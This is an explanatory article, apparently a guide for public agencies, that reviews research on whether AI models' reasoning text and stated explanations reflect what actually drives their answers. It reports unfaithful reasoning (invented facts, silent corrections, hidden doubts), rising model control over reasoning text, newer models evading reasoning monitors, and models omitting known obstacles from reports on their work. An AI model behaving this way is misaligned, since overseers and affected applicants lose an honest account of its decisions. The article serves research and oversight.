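Lanham and colleagues found that models relied heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. Larger models relied on it less on most tasks. The benefit of writing out the reasoning did not seem to come from the extra tokens alone or from the particular phrasing.

Those models predate reasoning models. Outsiders can run editing tests only where they can see and replace the raw reasoning text, which mostly means open-weight models. *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 100 medical questions, each asking for a clinical value worked out from a patient's notes. On average, the models got 32% right with their own reasoning and 29% with the reasoning section left empty. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B did slightly better without its reasoning (45% against 43%).

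So the reasoning text hardly affected how often these models were right. But an average can stay nearly the same when individual answers change in both directions, and 100 questions are too few to measure such a small gap precisely. A model given an empty reasoning section can also still write out its working in the answer.

### Giving one model's reasoning to another

Pal and colleagues mainly studied a different edit, replacing one model's reasoning with another's. They first had a separate model remove any statement of the final answer from the reasoning, so that the models receiving it couldn't just copy the answer. Sharing reasoning raised the models' rate of agreement with one another on the medical questions from 25% to 66%. The models also converged on the same wrong answers.

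Scores depended heavily on the quality of the borrowed reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B scored 43% with its own reasoning but 24% with reasoning from the smallest model in the study. OpenThinker-7B improved from 24% with its own reasoning to 44% with GPT-OSS's.

Swapping the reasoning text changed the models' answers a lot, even though leaving it empty had little effect. The most likely explanation is that a model can often manage without reasoning text but will follow whatever text is there. A deletion test can therefore make the text look less influential than it is.

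This matters to any agency that wants a second AI system to check the first. A reviewing model that reads the assistant's paragraph about full shifts is likely to recommend refusal too, and the caseworker would learn very little from its agreement. It would be safer to give the reviewing model only the applicant's file and then compare the two recommendations. The UK's AI Security Institute has a related concern that models from the same family may share blind spots, according to Exame.

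Training can change a model's reasoning so that other models given it agree more often without becoming more accurate. Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model on medical calculations with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Five other models that received its reasoning agreed with one another 11% of the time before the training and 39% afterwards, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%. With a small Llama model, agreement and accuracy both rose.

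### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Planting hints and editing reasoning are both artificial, so a critic could say that they reveal little about normal use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) did neither. They asked models ordinary comparison questions, such as whether one town has a larger area than another, and then asked the same question with the towns swapped. Unless there is a tie, exactly one of the two answers should be yes.

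When asked a yes-or-no question comparing the release dates of two films, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered yes 25 times out of 25 with the films in one order and 23 times out of 25 with the order reversed. Each answer came with a plausible argument, but the model gave different release dates for one of the films, whose date it turned out to be unable to recall.

The researchers built 7,400 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one version than on the other, and its errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. For instance, a model might answer yes all ten times when yes is correct and six times when no is correct, giving accuracies of 100% and 40%. That pair would count if the model also leaned towards yes on similar questions.

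In an early version of the paper, the rates ranged from 3.2% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a low limit on reasoning length to 19.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A later version reports much lower rates, so the evidence that the pattern exists is stronger than the evidence for how often it occurs.

More reasoning did not always help. When the researchers raised Claude's reasoning allowance from 1,024 tokens to 64,000, its rate rose from 3.2% to about 7%. The model had often declined to answer for lack of information when the allowance was short. It declined far less with the longer allowance, but in some of those cases it invented facts to support a yes or a no, which would have served a caseworker worse than a refusal.

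Arcuschin and colleagues read 227 of the contradictory pairs themselves. In most models, the most common pattern was a change in the stated facts. Some models switched standards, for example by measuring a city by its official boundary in one answer and by its wider area in the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning usually gave the same reasoning both times and failed to reverse its answer, which looks more like a plain error than a rationalisation.

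The researchers also acknowledge a more innocent explanation for the changed facts. The wording of a question might affect which facts the model retrieves, and those facts might then genuinely determine the answer. However, they found that the model's internal activity already partly reflected the lean towards yes or no before the reasoning began. Many of the pairs were also close calls, as disputed benefit claims are, and a small lean is most likely to decide the answer in such cases.

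An agency can run a version of this test without seeing any reasoning text. It can ask the assistant whether the applicant meets the guideline, then ask in a separate conversation whether the applicant fails to meet it. If the assistant answers yes to both, neither set of reasons deserves much weight.

Arcuschin and colleagues also found errors that models silently corrected. In one school problem, a man has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left. GPT-4o wrote an equation in which the number left was twice itself, then used the right figure, 2 × 70 = 140, in a later step and reached the correct total without mentioning the change. The error could be a harmless slip of notation, but the answer did not follow from the steps as written. Such corrections seemed rarer than in older models. On problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition, models with extended reasoning more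 often took a different kind of shortcut, reaching a correct answer through plainly illogical steps.

### When the model needs the text

Reasoning text still has value despite these results, but how much it can be trusted depends on whether the model needs it to reach the answer. A standard language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it writes something. A longer calculation has to go through the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper whose endorsers include Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, bases much of its case for reading models' reasoning on this limit. It also warns that the opportunity to monitor models this way may be fragile.

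There is good evidence that the text is useful in such cases. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that detection generally improves as the reasoning gets longer. Astra also appears unable to reason through a hard task while disguising that reasoning as text about something else.

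But models need written reasoning for fewer and fewer tasks. The AI Security Institute tested models on competition maths problems without written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol solved half of the problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved half of those that take 30.9 minutes, more than eight times as long. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Separately, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, but stresses that its methods are rough.

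OpenAI has no current plans to let customers switch Astra's reasoning off. Even with reasoning on, Astra writes shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often writes little or none. According to the system card, this accounts for most of the drop in how much a monitor can learn from Astra's reasoning.

Length does not explain all of it. In one of OpenAI's tests, which resembles a hint test, the experimenters changed something in a set of health questions, and a second model had to judge from the reasoning whether the change had influenced the answer. Astra's answers shifted, but its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale", even when it was long. However, its final answers acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so a doctor who read only the answer would have been somewhat better informed with Astra.

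In November 2026 OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), which examines where these changes come from in the stages of building a model. Pachocki and colleagues found that two things improve a model's ability to work without written reasoning. These are lower perplexity, meaning that the model predicts text better after its initial training, and certain changes to its architecture. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up, although they call their measures imperfect.

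The finding about perplexity is worrying because developers improve models largely by making them better at predicting text. A post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link. It also cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers several times before producing a token. If the report is right, Astra can perform more steps without writing them down than a standard model can.

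According to the Russian business magazine Инк, earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model with short reasoning. Developers can then choose the smaller model, which is easier to monitor. But it uses more computing power, so a company that handles millions of requests has a financial reason to prefer the stronger one.

Training can also make a model's reasoning more revealing. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. In their tests, this stage made ordinary models' reasoning more relevant to the final answer. It also made models easier to monitor again after earlier training had made their reasoning less revealing. The approach is promising, but reasoning can be informative about an output without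 disclosing its cause. For example, someone who reads the paragraph about full shifts can predict that the assistant will recommend refusal without learning about the earlier decision.

A benefits claim is unlikely to pass the test of necessity, because it doesn't require a long calculation. The assistant has to read four documents, compare four days in seven with a threshold of one half, and decide whether to believe the doctor or the employer. Maths results don't transfer directly to such judgements, but a model that can solve a half-hour maths problem without writing anything down probably doesn't need a written paragraph to recommend refusal. Reasoning text is therefore weaker evidence for judgement calls, where the applicant most needs a true account, than for long calculations, which a reader could check anyway.

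### How far models can shape the text

Reasoning text is also less trustworthy if a model can alter it on instruction. In March 2026 this looked like a minor concern. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, each combining an ordinary problem with an instruction about the style or content of the reasoning. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but continued anyway. OpenAI called the low compliance reassuring, but said it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay that way.

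Six months later it had risen sharply. Longer texts are harder to control, so the system card compares models on reasoning texts of similar length. In texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. The AI Security Institute found a similar jump in its own test, from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 93% for Astra.

OpenAI is still investigating the cause. Astra's control rose during reinforcement learning, whereas that of one open-weight model in the March study fell more than tenfold during the same kind of training. Pachocki and colleagues report that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase control. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's reasoning.

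A model's ability to shape its reasoning text is not evidence that it is hiding anything. In some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over that text were no better at getting past a monitor, Инк reports. The trend is still a concern. GPT-6.2 Astra, since released, is better than its predecessor at evading reasoning monitors in some tests, according to OpenAI's summary, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

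Greater control over written reasoning could cause trouble even in an office where nobody intends to deceive. Suppose the agency tells its assistant to reason only in the guideline's terms and to disregard earlier decisions. An assistant with little control over its reasoning might well mention an earlier refusal that still influenced it. An assistant with more control could leave the refusal out and still be influenced by it, so the agency's records would look better but the agency would know less about how its assistant works.

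### Reasoning text as the record of a decision

An agency may want to store the reasoning text so that it can later show an appeal panel how the assistant reached its recommendation. The text is worth keeping because it can reveal a misread document or a wrong date. But the agency should file it as what the model wrote before it answered, and should not present it to the panel as the reason for the refusal. To support a stronger claim, the agency has to rerun a sample of cases with the reasoning or the documents changed, so it also needs to store the exact input and the model version.

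Omissions are a particular problem in a record because someone reading it a year later has nothing to compare it with. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI found both of its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

An agency can also arrange the work so that the recommendation has to depend on the text. In one request, a model would read the file and write down its findings. In a second, a model that had not seen the file would make a recommendation from only those findings and the guideline. Everything specific to the applicant would then reach the second model through the findings, which the caseworker could check line by line. The earlier refusal might still have coloured the findings, and the work of Pal and colleagues suggests that the second model would tend to follow any mistakes in them. But the refusal could no longer affect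 the recommendation without leaving some trace in text that the caseworker can read.

Even the raw text may be hard to use. The AI Security Institute found that Astra's reasoning can generally be followed, but is more compressed than that of earlier models and contains more unclear phrases. An appeal panel might need someone to interpret it.

Most agencies that use a hosted model will have only a summary of its reasoning, which is an even weaker record than the full reasoning. They can't run editing tests on a summary, because the answer never depended on it. The argument from necessity doesn't apply to summaries either, because a summary can leave out the line that mattered even though the model may have needed every line of its reasoning for a long calculation.

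In the institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. The rate may be lower for benefits claims, which are much shorter, but an agency that relies on summaries should count how many are blank. A blank field could mean that the model wrote no reasoning or that the service failed to return a summary. The agency should store the number of reasoning tokens billed for each decision, which would help to distinguish the two.

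## Experiments on how models weigh conflicting sources

In the benefits case, the doctor and the employer disagree, so the recommendation depends on how much weight the assistant gives each. Researchers have run experiments with sources that any adviser ought to weigh, unlike the clues in hint tests, which shouldn't affect an answer at all. The researchers change one feature of a source, such as its statistics, track record or name, and measure how much the answer changes.

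### One analyst against three other sources

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested six models in over a million trials. In each trial, a model reads a workplace message thread in which four sources give figures for the same quantity, and someone asks it for a best estimate. In one scenario, an investment firm wants to know what share of a company's customers stay with it. The sources are a senior partner, a bank, an outside company and the firm's analyst. The other scenarios concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

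The analyst's figure appears in one of six forms:

- on its own;
- with a sound method;
- with a sound method and valid statistics;
- with a sound method and impossible statistics;
- with technical jargon that doesn't fit the task;
- with that jargon and some statistics.

In the investment scenario, the analyst has studied 2,400 accounts and found that 75% of customers stay. The impossible version gives a 95% confidence interval, a range that shows how precise the figure is, of 74.97% to 75.03%. The standard error for 2,400 accounts is

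√(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.0088,

so the interval should extend about 1.7 percentage points either side, from 73.3% to 76.7%. The reported interval is nearly 60 times too narrow. The analyst would have needed about eight million accounts to get it.

The researchers measure the analyst's influence with the Source Preference Index (SPI), which they adapted from psychological research on how people take advice:

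SPI = (model's estimate − mean of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − mean of the other sources).

In one trial the other sources averaged about 82%, the analyst said 49%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled on 52% to 55%. Taking the midpoint, 53.5%, gives

(53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82) = −28.5 / −33 ≈ 0.86.

An index of 0 means the model stayed with the other sources, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. A plain average of all four sources would give 0.25, so Claude gave the analyst's figure far more than equal weight.

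The index is unreliable when the sources nearly agree. If the others average 50% and the analyst says 49%, a random one-point change can move the index from 0 to 1. Pradhan and Goley therefore compare trials only when the same number of sources side with the analyst in each. Their main results come from trials in which no other source sides with the analyst.

### Statistics that cannot be right

A sound method with valid statistics raised the SPI by about 0.45 on average compared with a bare figure. That is reasonable, since a described study deserves more weight than an unexplained number. Unsuitable jargon had little effect. But impossible statistics, which a careful reader would give no credit, added about 74% as much influence to a sound method as valid ones did. For example, if the method alone gives an SPI of 0.40 and valid statistics raise it to 0.50, impossible statistics would raise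 it to about 0.47.

The 74% is an average of quite different results. Pradhan and Goley also calculated each source's share of the total influence on the estimate. In the investment scenario, the analyst's share with Claude Opus 4.5 was 72% with valid statistics and 60% with either impossible statistics or none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 followed the same pattern. For these models, supplying an impossible interval neither raised nor lowered the analyst's influence compared with supplying no statistics. In public health, every model gave the analyst more influence with impossible statistics than with valid ones.

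The flaws in the other two scenarios are harder to spot. The advertising test covered 14 regions. There are 3,432 ways to choose seven regions out of 14, so the test could not produce a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003, but the analyst reported 0.00003. In the public health scenario, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between two kinds of measurement that are too noisy to correlate above about 0.75. A higher correlation looks like better evidence to anyone who doesn't know that limit.

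To test whether the models could spot these flaws, the researchers showed them each claim alone and asked for a statistical review. The models named the specific flaw in at least 95% of reviews for the investment claim. For the public health claim, five of the six models did so in 75% to 97% of reviews, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%. Rates for the advertising claim ranged from 0% to 23%, so the advertising result may only show that the models didn't recognize the flaw. The public health result is the best evidence that models can know a figure is wrong and still rely on it. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the review prompt invited criticism and the models also found fault with every valid claim.

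Opus caught the impossible interval every time it saw the claim alone, but in the investment threads it questioned the interval in its reasoning only 15% of the time. It still endorsed the analyst in 65% of the threads where it questioned the interval. Sonnet questioned the interval in 29% of threads and still endorsed the analyst in about half of those. In the other two scenarios, no model questioned the figure in more than 7% of threads, and most models usually endorsed the analyst even then. These counts exclude GPT-5.4 because its raw reasoning is not available to customers. A language model did the counting, and it agreed only moderately with a human about what counted as questioning a figure.

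In one public health thread, Opus wrote in its reasoning that the correlation of 0.97 "could reflect overfitting", meaning that the analyst's model might have matched past data too closely to be trusted. In its answer, Opus cited the same correlation as a strength and did not mention this doubt.

Still, the models' stated reasons were partly true. Their explanations typically cited the rigor of the analyst's method, and the experiment confirms that the description of the method influenced them. An explanation can therefore be accurate but incomplete, and still rest on bad evidence. If the assistant in the benefits case gives a report's greater thoroughness as its reason for relying on it, the caseworker has to check the report as well as the explanation.

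Some threads also mentioned a conflict of interest, such as an advertising agency that reported good results while asking the client to double its fee. These disclosures changed the SPI by only 0.018 on average. A caseworker would want to know that an employer is in dispute with the applicant over sick pay, but noting it in the file may barely change the assistant's advice. However, the disclosures were brief asides, and a plainer warning might have more effect.

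### Do warnings help?

An agency could tell its assistant to be more careful. Pradhan and Goley found that a general instruction to evaluate all sources critically had no meaningful effect. They then told the models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent and to flag any that were not. This lowered the analyst's influence, but usually whether or not the statistics were valid:

| Model | Fall in SPI, impossible statistics | Fall in SPI, valid statistics |
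|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

A checklist that named the exact checks to perform had mixed effects. It lowered Opus's SPI by 0.39 for impossible statistics and 0.18 for valid ones, but raised Qwen's for both. The researchers conclude that warnings produce blanket suspicion. This is true of most of the models, but Opus partly distinguished between valid and impossible statistics. So did GPT-5.4 when it had the checklist, as its SPI fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and 0.04 for valid ones. A checklist also requires someone to know in advance what might be wrong.

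### Probes inside two models

Pradhan and Goley also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the numbers that two open-weight models compute as they read. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, so it could not succeed by memorising the wording. Each score below is the probability that the probe correctly tells apart one example of each kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

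| What the probe had to tell apart | Qwen 32B | OLMo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and unsuitable methods, in the thread | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Valid and impossible statistics, in the thread | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Valid and impossible statistics, claim shown alone | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Both models therefore carried a general signal for whether the method suited the task. A signal for whether the numbers were possible was detectable when the claim stood alone, but not in the thread. (The last row also counts probes that got the answer consistently backwards, because the signal pointed in opposite directions in different scenarios.)

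These models seem to lack a general signal for impossible numbers, but some trace of the flaw may remain. A probe trained and tested within the investment scenario identified the impossible interval in OLMo almost perfectly, even in the thread, although it may only have responded to the unusual digits.

A probe can show that a model contains some information, but not that the model uses it. The researchers therefore scrambled Qwen's internal representation of the words the analyst used to present the claim, then restored it one layer at a time to see how much of the original estimate came back. These words strongly affected the estimate when no other source supported the analyst, and hardly at all when most sources did. The results were almost identical for valid and impossible statistics.

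Qwen had to answer immediately in this test, so the results describe its state before any reasoning. But reasoning doesn't appear to fix the problem. Four of the models can run with or without reasoning, and they gave valid and impossible statistics similar weight either way.

### Recognising the better source without using it

The thread experiment required models to work out for themselves that a source was unreliable. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) included information about the sources' reliability in the case file. They wrote 500 fictional cases and tested 13 models on them. In a typical case, two observers disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. The file shows that one observer's earlier reports were right in seven of eight checks, and the other's in four of eight.

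The researchers ask the model which observer has the better record. In a separate conversation, they ask which location the evidence supports. They then swap the two records, leave everything else unchanged and ask again. The effect of the swap is

The measure is the share of cases in which the model sides with observer B when B has the better record, minus the share in which it does so when B has the worse record.

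If a model sides with B in 70% of cases when B has the better record and in 37% when B has the worse one, the effect is 33 percentage points. An effect of 0 means the records made no overall difference, and 100 means the model always sided with the better record. The table shows results for the 300 most tightly controlled cases and how much the order of the text affected the answer.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of text order |
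|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.2 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 1.0 point |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 2.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 13.8 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 points | 28.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 points | 43.7 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 8.2 points |

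All eight models could identify the more reliable observer, but some gave reliability almost no weight in their answers. Qwen3.5-27B's answer depended far more on the order of the evidence in the file than on reliability. If a caseworker asks an assistant which document is more trustworthy and gets a sensible reply, that reply is very weak evidence that the recommendation relied on that document.

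Zhang and colleagues did not set a right answer for these cases, but an effect of zero is hard to defend. An observer who is right half the time about two options provides no information. All else being equal, if an observer who is right seven times in eight disagrees with them, the odds are seven to one that the more reliable observer is right. GPT-6 Sol behaves as it should according to this calculation.

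The comparison between companies is less reliable because the Qwen models answered without reasoning, while the commercial models used their providers' settings. Some of the gap may therefore come from the settings. The models also tracked the observers' records less accurately than the table suggests. Qwen3.5-27B recalled both exact counts only about 55% of the time, and it never identified the two observers' records as equal when they were.

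Ordinary accuracy tests could miss these differences. When the file included a trusted check that settled where the binder was, all eight models in the table were right at least 96% of the time. An agency that tests two assistants on clear-cut claims might find them equally good and learn only later that they treat disputed claims quite differently.

Instructions had more effect here than in the thread experiment. Restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the effect of the swap from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B. Adding a general rule about how to weigh track records, quality, independence and timing raised it to 64.4 points. Perhaps the rule worked because the file stated the track records outright, whereas a model has to calculate that a confidence interval is too narrow. The rule had almost no such effect on a smaller Qwen model. The researchers measured whether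 the models' choices changed, not whether those choices became more accurate.

### Repetition and independent evidence

Two reports that agree can provide twice as much evidence as one, or no more than one, depending on whether they are independent. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each report is right 80% of the time. One report in favour makes the odds 4 to 1 that the claim is true, a probability of 80%. A second, independent report in favour multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second report copies the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

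Many sources are partly independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) uses a formula from survey statistics for how many independent reports a group of related ones is worth:

m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)],

where m is the number of reports and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Four reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent ones, and no number of such reports is ever worth more than two. The formula assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that every pair of reports is equally correlated, so it is only a rough guide for a case file.

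Zhang and colleagues tested whether models distinguish repeated evidence from new evidence. They started with one messenger who passed on one observation, then had the messenger repeat it, then added a second messenger who passed on the same observation, and finally gave the second messenger a separate observation. Only the separate observation is new evidence about the binder. GPT-5.4's choices moved by 2.7, 1.3 and 75.0 points at these three steps, which is close to ideal. Claude Opus 4.7's moved by 17.3, 9.7 and 27.0 points, so repetition alone affected it noticeably. Repetition made GPT-6 Sol 23 points less likely to accept the report, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain why.

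Repetition had a stronger effect on older and mostly smaller models. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's nationality. They then added a fictional source to each table and measured how this changed the probability of each answer. The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

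When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's. They compared three versions:

- Two accounts posted identical tables, which shifted the preference by about 34 points.
- One account's table appeared twice, which shifted it by about 30 points.
- Two accounts shared a single table, which shifted it by only about 6 points.

The models responded mainly to the repeated text and much less to the number of sources behind it. Telling them that repetition should not influence their choice helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% in one small model.

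This matters for retrieval because a search can easily return several passages that derive from one document. If the agency's file contains the employer's letter, an email that quotes it and a case note that summarises it, the assistant may receive the same claim three times. Removing exact copies won't catch the quotation or the summary.

According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), AI systems that check one another may also provide less independent information than their number suggests if they share a document collection or a tool. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) uses a stricter test than the binder cases because it compares models' answers with the exact probability that reports from a shared source justify.

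### What models say about sources and what they do

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, and compared the answers with how the models had resolved conflicts. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the actual one but stronger, and in 38 it was in the opposite direction. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B gave more weight to younger people's information but, when asked, named older people as more credible.

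The models' stated preferences were also more alike than their behaviour. An agency that asked several assistants which sources they trust would therefore overestimate how similarly they behave.

These sources were made up, but *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models also have strong preferences among real news outlets, academic journals and online shops, and that these preferences are similar across models.

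In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 12 AI agents that searched for items such as products, hotels and papers. The agents chose the item that met fewer of the user's requirements about two thirds of the time when it came from a favoured source and the better item came from a disfavoured one. They almost never chose the worse item when the sources were swapped. Putting a favoured source's name on an item made agents more likely to choose it. Supplying missing information about the items reduced the preference, so the agents may have used the source's name partly as a substitute for that information.

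Preferring official sources is often sensible, but Schuster and colleagues point out that no ranking is right in every context. In the benefits case, the earlier refusal is a government document that is good evidence of what the agency decided two years ago but poor evidence of how often the applicant can stand today. A model that gives extra weight to government sources might miss this distinction. It might also accept an official-looking heading at face value, since *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* finds that a message's claimed origin changes how much weight models give it, even when nothing confirms the claim.

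### Whether the answer admits that sources disagree

A caseworker would be less dependent on the assistant's weighting if the assistant said that the documents conflict. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, developed a way to measure this. Their software splits an answer into separate claims and checks each claim against every document. Older measures typically accept a claim if any document supports it. ConflictScore also looks for documents that contradict it, and produces two numbers:

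- the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts;
- the average, across all claims, of contradicting documents as a share of those that either support or contradict the claim.

The assistant's paragraph about the applicant makes two claims. The employer's letter supports the claim that the applicant worked full shifts until recently, and nothing in the file contradicts it. Suppose the letter and the earlier decision support the claim that the limitation is not present on most days, and the medical report contradicts it. Then one of the two claims is in conflict, a share of 0.5. The average is (0 + 1/3) / 2 ≈ 0.17. Lower scores are better. An answer saying that the employer and the doctor disagree could score 0, because the method counts a document as support even if it backs only part of a claim.

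Liu and colleagues gave three models web pages that disagreed about contentious questions and asked for short reports. Between 50% and 56% of the claims in the reports were in conflict. Telling the models to hedge and acknowledge disagreement hardly helped. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the share of claims in conflict fell from 51.3% to 50.4% with this instruction and to 50.2% with detailed rules. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules raised the share from 53.9% to 55.8%.

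These results may be too harsh. If a report says that one source claims X and another claims Y, a caseworker would find it helpful, but the software may treat it as two one-sided claims and count both as conflicts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe the results as suggestive. Their method also treats all documents as equally reliable, so it gives no credit to an answer that rightly dismisses a worthless source.

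Telling models about conflicts can still improve their answers. The researchers showed four models which of their claims conflicted and asked them to answer again. Where the method had found a conflict, the models corrected between 37% and 74% of their wrong answers and changed fewer than 4% of their right answers to wrong ones. In one such change, a model had correctly answered that chewing gum is not itself illegal in Singapore, but reversed its answer because several authoritative-looking documents contradicted it.

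### From invented threads to real case files

These experiments change one thing at a time, so they can show what changed an answer, which reading the model's reasons can't do. However, they can't measure how often the same thing happens in real advice. The threads always had four sources, and a real file rarely records how often a doctor's earlier reports proved correct. Schuster and colleagues also made the models choose an answer without reasoning, although most models still rarely abstained when they could.

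Apparent rigour can mislead people too. Pradhan and Goley cite an experiment in which a meaningless equation made non-experts rate research more highly. But none of the studies with threads, binders or tables gave the same material to people, so we can't tell from them whether a caseworker working alone would do better than the assistant. Most of the models tested are also no longer the newest. GPT-6 Sol's result on track records suggests that newer models may handle some of these tasks much better, but one model's result doesn't establish a trend.

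An agency can avoid much of this uncertainty by running the same tests on its own closed files. It can calculate the SPI wherever the assistant estimates a number. Suppose the medical report says four bad days a week, while the employer's letter and the earlier decision each imply one. If the assistant estimates two days, its SPI for the medical report is

(2 − 1) / (4 − 1) ≈ 0.33.

The guideline requires more than half of days, or 3.5 a week. The assistant would need an SPI above (3.5 − 1) / (4 − 1) ≈ 0.83 before its estimate favoured an award. The agency can then change one feature of the file and see whether the index moves:

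| Change to the file | What a sound assistant would do |
|---|---|
| Include the employer's letter twice | Keep the same estimate |
| Put the documents in a different order | Keep the same estimate |
| Note that the employer is in dispute with the applicant | Give the letter less weight |
| Make the medical report contradict itself about the number of days | Point out the contradiction and rely on the report less |
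| Add a second doctor's independent findings that agree with the first | Move towards the medical report |

The agency should run each version several times and compare the averages to allow for chance. It should also ask the assistant, in a separate conversation, which document deserves the most weight, and compare the answer with the measured effects. If the assistant names the medical report but its estimates hardly change when that report is changed, the agency shouldn't give applicants the assistant's account of how it weighed the evidence.

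## Examining internal computation and training models to describe it

Rerunning the assistant on an altered file can show that the earlier refusal changed the recommendation, but not how. Probes like Pradhan and Goley's don't show how it did so either, because a model may hold information without using it. Some researchers therefore trace the model's computation. Others train models to describe their own behaviour, then check the descriptions against what the models do.

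### Tracing a computation step by step

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out a method developed at Anthropic. It starts from the fact that a language model does two kinds of processing. Attention moves information between positions in the text, for example from a sentence in the medical report to the point where the answer begins. Neurons, units that each produce one number, then work on the information at each position. Neurons are hard to read because many of them respond to several things that seem unrelated. Circuit tracing gets round this in five steps:

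1. Train a substitute for the neurons. It consists of "features", which are inactive most of the time and often respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. Training penalises the substitute for reproducing the neurons' output badly and for having many features active at once.
2. Label each feature by reading the texts that activate it.
3. Run the model on one prompt and draw a graph of the active features, with an arrow wherever one feature raises or lowers the activity of another.
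4. Remove the parts of the graph that contribute little. This typically cuts the number of points tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explains.
5. Go back to the original model, suppress or boost some of the features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The strength of each arrow is the activity of the first feature multiplied by a weight. Suppose two features feed into a third. One has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5, and the other has an activity of 2 and a weight of −0.25. The third feature's total input is

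3 × 0.5 + 2 × (−0.25) = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

The contributions add up, much as they did in the credit score that turned down a borrower.

The fifth step is essential because the graph describes the substitute, which may not work the same way as the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento, which showed that it had used an intermediate step it never wrote down.

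### When the traced method differs from the stated one

The same model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other finds the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got this, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer again within that conversation and found the same two paths.

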